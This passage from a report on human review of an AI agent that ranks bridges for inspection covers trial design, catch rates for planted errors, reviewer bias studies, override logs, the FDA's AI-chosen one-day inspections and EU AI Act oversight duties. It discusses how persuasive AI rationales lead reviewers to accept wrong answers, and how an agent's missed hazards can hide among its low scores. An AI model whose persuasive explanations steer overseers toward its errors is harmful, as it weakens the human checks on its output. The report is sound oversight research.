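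Checking was harder in the other cases. A reader has to translate a written description of a visual puzzle back into shapes, which may take as much effort as solving it. A heatmap can show a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still needs the same skill to decide whether a shadow is a lesion. In the fact-checking study, every participant could click through to the source documents, so the explanations could add less. This account is plausible but unproven, because the studies also differed in their AI systems, error rates and participants.

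Readers who know little about a subject have more to gain from an explanation but are less likely to spot its errors. General expertise may not be enough either. One of the teaching videos placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the subject knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. An engineer who knows concrete decks well could similarly miss an error about how a river erodes foundations.

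Some statements in a bridge rationale are easier to check than others. A reviewer can check a stated deck rating against the record in seconds, and an inspection interval against the federal limits almost as quickly. Deciding whether an exception applies takes longer, and finding a hazard that neither the rationale nor the record mentions may require a site visit. Rationales should therefore help reviewers most with wrong ratings and intervals that break the limits, and least with missing facts. An agency can test this prediction by planting errors of each kind and reporting the catch rate for each.

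### A trial with bridge engineers

The trial has to be large enough to detect a useful improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from p₁ to p₂, using the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments of wrong recommendations that each group needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose engineers catch 40% of errors without rationales, and the agency wants to detect a rise to 55%. The formula gives about 170 judgments per group. But several judgments from one engineer provide less information than the same number from different engineers, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. To allow for this, the agency multiplies n by

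1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of wrong recommendations each engineer sees and ρ is the correlation between one engineer's judgments. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.1, the total rises to about 323 judgments, or 33 engineers in each group. A single state might struggle to spare 66 engineers, but several states could run the trial together.

The share of wrong recommendations is harder to choose. If the agent is normally wrong 10% of the time, an engineer has to review 100 bridges to see ten errors, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. Making a third of the recommendations wrong would cut this to 30 bridges. But engineers who keep finding errors may become more alert than in ordinary work, which could inflate the trial's catch rate. The law-school and fact-checking studies may have this problem, since the AI was wrong on 40% of the questions in the first and half the claims in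 the second.

The wrong recommendations also need realistic rationales. If researchers just change 24 months to 48 in a finished rationale, the text will contradict itself, which makes the error easy to catch. Using the agent's own mistakes is better where there are enough of them. For the rest, researchers can remove the scour rating from a record and have the agent write its recommendation and rationale from what remains. Reviewers would then see the full record, as they should in practice.

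A third group of 33 engineers could read a short template listing the ratings, the applicable limits and any missing items. This would test whether the agent's prose helps reviewers catch more errors than template text.

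## Running human review in an inspection programme

A trial with bridge engineers would show how many errors they catch under one set of working arrangements. An agency that puts an agent into daily use has to choose those arrangements itself, deciding which rationales people read, what they see first, what they record and who can overrule the agent.

### How many rationales engineers can read

Reading all 3,365 of the Connecticut agent's rationales at three minutes each would take

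3,365 × 3 / 60 ≈ 168 hours

This is about a month's work for one engineer, so a state could manage it. But the engineer would have to read 160 similar paragraphs a day, and three minutes on each is only long enough to compare a few ratings with the record. If checking old reports and drawings raised the time to 20 minutes per bridge, the job would take more than 1,100 hours.

The alternative is to read fewer rationales more carefully. Engineers can start with the agent's first 300 bridges. The agency can add bridges on which the agent and the rule-based index disagree, such as those in the index's first 300 but not the agent's. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85, which would put about 120 bridges in this group if both followed a bell curve. Engineers can then read a random sample of the other 2,945.

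Suppose that 60 of the agent's recommendations contain a serious error: 10 in its first 300, 15 among the 120 disagreements and 35 among the rest. If engineers catch 40% of the errors in the rationales they read, the options compare as follows:

| What engineers read | Rationales | Hours | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,365 | 168 | 24 |
| The agent's first 300 | 300 | 15 | 4 |
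| The first 300 and the disagreements | 420 | 21 | 10 |
| Both groups and 300 random low scores | 720 | 36 | 11 |

These error counts are invented, but disagreements are a sensible priority because when the two methods disagree about a bridge, at least one must have misplaced it. The main purpose of the random sample is to estimate how many errors remain in the rationales that nobody reads, so it is useful even though it takes 15 hours to catch one or two errors. Without it, the agency in this example would not know that more than half of the agent's serious errors were among its low scores.

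An agent that overlooks a hazard on a bridge will often give it a low score, so the agent's most dangerous mistakes may be at the bottom of its ranking. The low score can also delay the inspection that would reveal the mistake. If engineers read only high scores, they will find bridges that the agent ranked too high but never those it ranked too low. Developers who respond to that feedback by lowering scores could make the agent miss more hazards.

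Disagreement with the index won't reveal mistakes that both methods make, such as overlooking scour. The agency should therefore add to the review every bridge over water with a low or missing scour rating, whatever its priority score. Software can find these bridges and check every recommended interval against the federal limits, so neither step takes up reading time.

### Low-risk sites at the FDA

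The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses AI to help choose where to send inspectors and where a short visit is enough. In June 2025 it introduced Elsa, a language-model tool for its staff. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's AI-Assisted Review* (2025) quotes the agency's statement that staff were using Elsa to "identify high-priority inspection targets". RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool Elsa* that Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said AI was helping inspectors find "high-yield" targets. The FDA later offered all employees AI agents for multi-step work, including inspections, and it describes these tools as optional and subject to human oversight.

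In April 2026 the FDA began a pilot of one-day inspections at lower-risk sites, which would normally get longer visits. Its announcement (FDA, 2026) lists the selection criteria as product type, previous inspection outcomes and operational characteristics. The announcement doesn't mention AI, but *Makary announces one-day inspection pilot for low-risk facilities* (Eglovitch, 2026), a report from the conference where Makary presented the pilot, says that AI would identify the sites. Richardson and Snow (2026), in *One Day at a Time*, an article on an FDA law blog, note that the agency has not disclosed which AI tools it uses, what data they receive or what threshold it uses to classify a site as low-risk.

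The agency has said more about human review during the visit. Investigators can extend an inspection or widen its scope, and can still record violations on a Form 483, the FDA's standard list of inspection observations. Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* reports the agency's assurance that staff are in the loop "at every stage" of work with Elsa. But Richardson and Snow found no clear public account of how Elsa relates to site scoring, and it is unclear from the assurance whether anyone checks a low-risk label before it leads to a shorter visit.

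That check matters because AI outputs can vary from one query to the next, as FDA official Steven Musser told the same conference (Turow, 2026, *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*). He also said that an inspection driven entirely by AI was still theoretical. If a language model assigns the risk labels, the agency could run the model several times on each site and send any site with inconsistent labels to a person.

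Investigators had completed about 46 one-day inspections by late April, and most ended with no action needed. The sites may well have been in good order, or one day may have been too short to find the problems. The agency plans to measure how long the visits last, how often investigators extend them and how useful the findings are. None of these measures shows how many problems investigators missed. The agency could estimate that number by fully inspecting a random sample of the sites that AI labelled low-risk. The sample would need more than 46 sites, because even if full inspections of 46 had found nothing serious, up to 6% of such sites could still have serious problems.

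The FDA also intends to use the results to improve its risk models. If an investigator misses a problem on a short visit, the result would enter the data as evidence that the site is safe, which could entrench the mistake. Outsiders can't easily check for this because the FDA's public database gives an end date for each inspection but no start date. Medmarc's *FDA Unveils Upgrades for the Agency's Elsa AI Agent* notes that this makes it hard to tell which visits lasted one day.

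Makary resigned soon after the announcement, but Foley & Lardner's *FDA's One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026) reported in June that there was no indication the pilot would change. The agency scheduled it to run until September 30, the end of the fiscal year. In an August article for the FDA (2026), two officials described a new council to coordinate inspections. The agency carried out more than 17,000 inspections in fiscal 2025. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* also reports an agreement between the agency's drug centre and its inspections office on coordinating their work.

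### Deciding before seeing the advice

A bridge agency could protect reviewers from bad advice by having them choose an inspection interval before they see the agent's. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had everyone in their experiments answer first. In one experiment, 192 people each answered four hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they chose between two answers and gave a probability, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answers were right for three of each person's four questions.

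Committing to an answer first did little to protect participants from the model's errors. After talking to the model, they typically raised their odds on its answer by a factor of 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 71%, lower than if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

The study had no comparison group that skipped the first answer, so deciding first may still have helped a little. The participants knew little about the subjects, and on their own they were right only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A bridge engineer's first answer should be much better. In the teaching-video experiment described earlier, experts who scored first rarely changed their scores, whether the AI's advice was good or bad.

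When engineers decide first, the agency also learns what they would have done without the agent. It needs to know this to measure whether the rationales help. But the engineers then have to work through the record without a summary. An agency could reserve this step for proposals to lengthen an inspection interval, where a mistake is most dangerous, and for the random sample.

### Arguments for more than one answer

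Another approach is to show the evidence for several answers without recommending one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany who had to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several laws with none selected, and a third worked without AI. Everyone in the two AI groups saw one illegal post with correct help and one with incorrect help.

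| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against several laws |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3.4 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

This is a large improvement in catching errors, and it was greatest when the AI favoured a law that was wrong but close to the right one. A bridge agent makes a similar mistake when it cites the 48-month provision for a bridge that meets most but not all of the provision's conditions. However, the design both added arguments and removed the preselected answer. The arguments still favoured the wrong law when the AI was wrong, and those for other laws were often weak or just placeholders. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from not recommending an answer.

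The arguments could still lower overall accuracy if the AI is usually right. With e as the AI's error rate, the two designs give equally many correct decisions when

0.867(1 − e) + 0.46e = 0.82(1 − e) + 0.74e

which happens when e is about 14%. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the single suggestion leaves 54 of its errors uncorrected and the arguments leave 26. But people also go wrong in about 162 of the other 900 cases with the arguments, compared with 120 for the single suggestion. The drop in accuracy when the AI was right was not statistically significant, so this cost may not be real. Even if it is, a bridge agency might accept it, since rejecting good advice often means only an unnecessary early visit.

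In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the model. Reading the arguments made them less likely to adopt the model's answer and more accurate when that answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. The probabilities they gave also matched their actual accuracy less closely.

For bridges, the screen could show the ratings and the federal limits, then the case for each permitted interval, and reveal the agent's choice only after the engineer has chosen. It should not include a case for an interval that the limits rule out, because a persuasive case for an illegal option can only do harm. If each review took 16% longer, as in the social-network experiment, reading all the Connecticut rationales would take only about 27 more hours.

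Agencies often ask reviewers to justify their decisions in writing, partly to make them think harder. In a study by Sekwenz and colleagues, participants who saw arguments chose the right law more often when the AI was wrong, but two people who graded the participants' written reasons found no reliable difference between the three groups. An agency that judged its review process by the quality of engineers' written reasons could easily miss such an improvement.

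### Prompts and checklists

A forcing function makes people think before they can continue, for example by answering a question about the AI's assumptions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two forcing functions with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth was given neither task.

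People prompted to look for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those prompted to consider what might go wrong, but neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt. Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, although combining them did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Engineers' preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing a review screen.

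The paper also contradicts itself about the assumption prompt. In the raw results, the group given this prompt gave the most accurate feedback. In the analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without a prompt. The adjusted analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and the difference between tasks with and without errors. A likely explanation is that it counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. If so, the prompt more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback; if not, it cut them by more than half. An agency should wait for a correction or run its own test before relying on this result.

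Having the AI suggest what to check has also given disappointing results. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check that answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4 alone. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did significantly worse, but the difference disappeared after the researchers changed the instructions and pay.

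Whenever GPT-4 was wrong, subject experts judged that at least one question on its list was likely to help, though often fewer than half were. But participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Spending 20 minutes on each bridge therefore won't necessarily make a review reliable.

The checklist of required facts that engineers write for grading is different because it doesn't come from the AI. Reviewers could use it too, with software marking the facts missing from the record. No study here tested such a list with inspectors. It might help because readers are much worse at noticing omissions than contradictions, and a blank field on the screen makes an omission visible. An agency should include the list in its own trial before relying on it.

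### Who can overrule whom

Shortening an interval costs an extra visit, while lengthening one can leave a hazard unexamined for years. It makes sense to let one engineer shorten an interval but require two to lengthen it. One possible arrangement is:

| Recommendation | What the engineer does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| A longer interval than last time | Chooses an interval from the record, then reads the rationale | A second engineer has to approve any extension |
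| A high score, or a disagreement with the index | Compares the rationale with the record | The reviewing engineer can shorten the interval |
| A river bridge with a low or missing scour rating | Fills the gaps in the record, then has the agent run again | The reviewing engineer can shorten the interval |
| A low score in the random sample | Chooses an interval without seeing the score, then reads the rationale | The reviewing engineer can shorten the interval, and a serious error leads to a larger sample |

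Nobody can approve an interval beyond the federal limit, regardless of the rationale. The second engineer should look at the record before reading the first engineer's reasons, or the second opinion may be little more than agreement with the first.

Decisions to shorten inspection intervals still need some control. If inspectors have time for 300 extra visits, moving one bridge into the first 300 pushes another out. The programme manager should see which bridge loses its place and approve the exchange. Otherwise, many individually cautious decisions could delay inspections that matter more.

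### What overrides can teach the agency

O'Donncha and colleagues report that staff at the 14 sites where IBM's maintenance agent is in live use overrode it mainly because of local knowledge or pending operational changes. The researchers take this as support for keeping people involved, but they don't report how many times staff overrode the agent or whether the staff's decisions turned out better than the agent's.

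Reviewers' reasons for rejecting a recommendation are still informative. Someone who knows that a pump will be replaced next month can rightly reject a recommendation to inspect it, even if the agent reasoned perfectly from the record it had. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment on people checking AI answers, and concluded that its results were probably good partly because people knew things the models didn't. Human review may be most valuable where engineers know something that isn't in the record.

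An override log should therefore separate different reasons for disagreeing:

- **Missing fact:** the engineer knows something that the record lacks, such as a recent repair. The agency should update the record.
- **Misreading:** the record has the fact, but the agent ignored it or got it wrong. The developers should investigate.
- **Wrong rule:** the agent cited a clause that doesn't apply or is out of date. Someone should correct the document store.
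- **Judgment:** the engineer accepts the facts and the rule but weighs the risk differently. If this happens often, the agency may need a clearer policy.

Each entry also needs the original recommendation and rationale, the final interval, the people who approved it, and the model and document versions. If the engineer chose an interval before seeing the advice, the log should include that interval too.

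The agency can then compare these decisions with what inspectors find at the next visit. It has to do the same for recommendations that engineers accepted, because it can't tell from overrides alone which errors the engineers missed. Defects and repairs are better evidence than a one-point change in a rating, which may only reflect a different inspector. Early results will overrepresent shortened intervals. If engineers cut one interval to 12 months and extend another to 48, the agency will learn about the shortened one three years sooner.

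### When managers can see who followed the AI

A log that helps the agency improve its agent can also change how engineers behave. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 online workers to categorise images. The workers chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. An evaluator's rating affected their chances of a better-paid second job. Some knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

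Workers switched from their first answer to the AI's in 30.5% of cases when their use of AI was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy was 79.1% when their use was private and 76.4% when it was visible. Workers whose use was visible spent slightly longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing when to follow the AI, so they rejected good advice along with bad.

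This happened even though the workers knew the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their good work history didn't help. They mainly worried that following the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. They had some reason to worry, because when rehired workers rated one another, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

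Engineers with secure jobs may care less about such impressions than freelancers hoping for more work. The AI's advice was also good enough that ignoring it lowered accuracy, whereas following a less reliable agent less often might help. But an agency that publishes each engineer's override rate, or sets a target for it, risks encouraging engineers to override the AI in order to look independent. A speed target could have the opposite effect, since accepting a recommendation is usually quicker than challenging it.

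The agency can reduce this risk by keeping individual override rates out of performance reviews. The people who improve the agent need to know what engineers changed and why, but they rarely need the engineers' names. If managers want to assess individual reviewers, planted errors are a fairer test because they show which mistakes an engineer misses and which good recommendations the engineer rejects.

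### What the law requires

US bridge rules require agencies to justify longer inspection intervals, but don't require a long written justification for every bridge. Before an agency starts using 48-month intervals, it must notify the Federal Highway Administration in writing. An AI-written rationale can record how a bridge meets each condition for a longer interval, but it can't replace that notice, or the expert panel and federal approval required for 72-month intervals.

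Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system automatically. That aim is reasonable, but the participants in Recchia's experiments knew that the model was sometimes wrong and still moved towards its wrong answers. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

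It isn't clear whether these duties cover inspection ranking. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that ranks bridges for inspection doesn't control traffic, and a person makes the final decision. But the Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people, and an agent that repeatedly overlooked scour could endanger them. Article 6 exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, if they pose no significant risk. A European road agency should get legal advice before relying on that exemption, especially if its engineers never read most of the rationales. A Connecticut agency that uses an agent only on its own bridges is outside the Act's scope.

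The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, with December 2, 2027 as the latest start date for the uses in Annex III, so agencies should check the amended text for the current start date.

Article 26 also requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. A bridge agency should keep them much longer, because it can't compare a 24-month recommendation with the next inspection until two years have passed.
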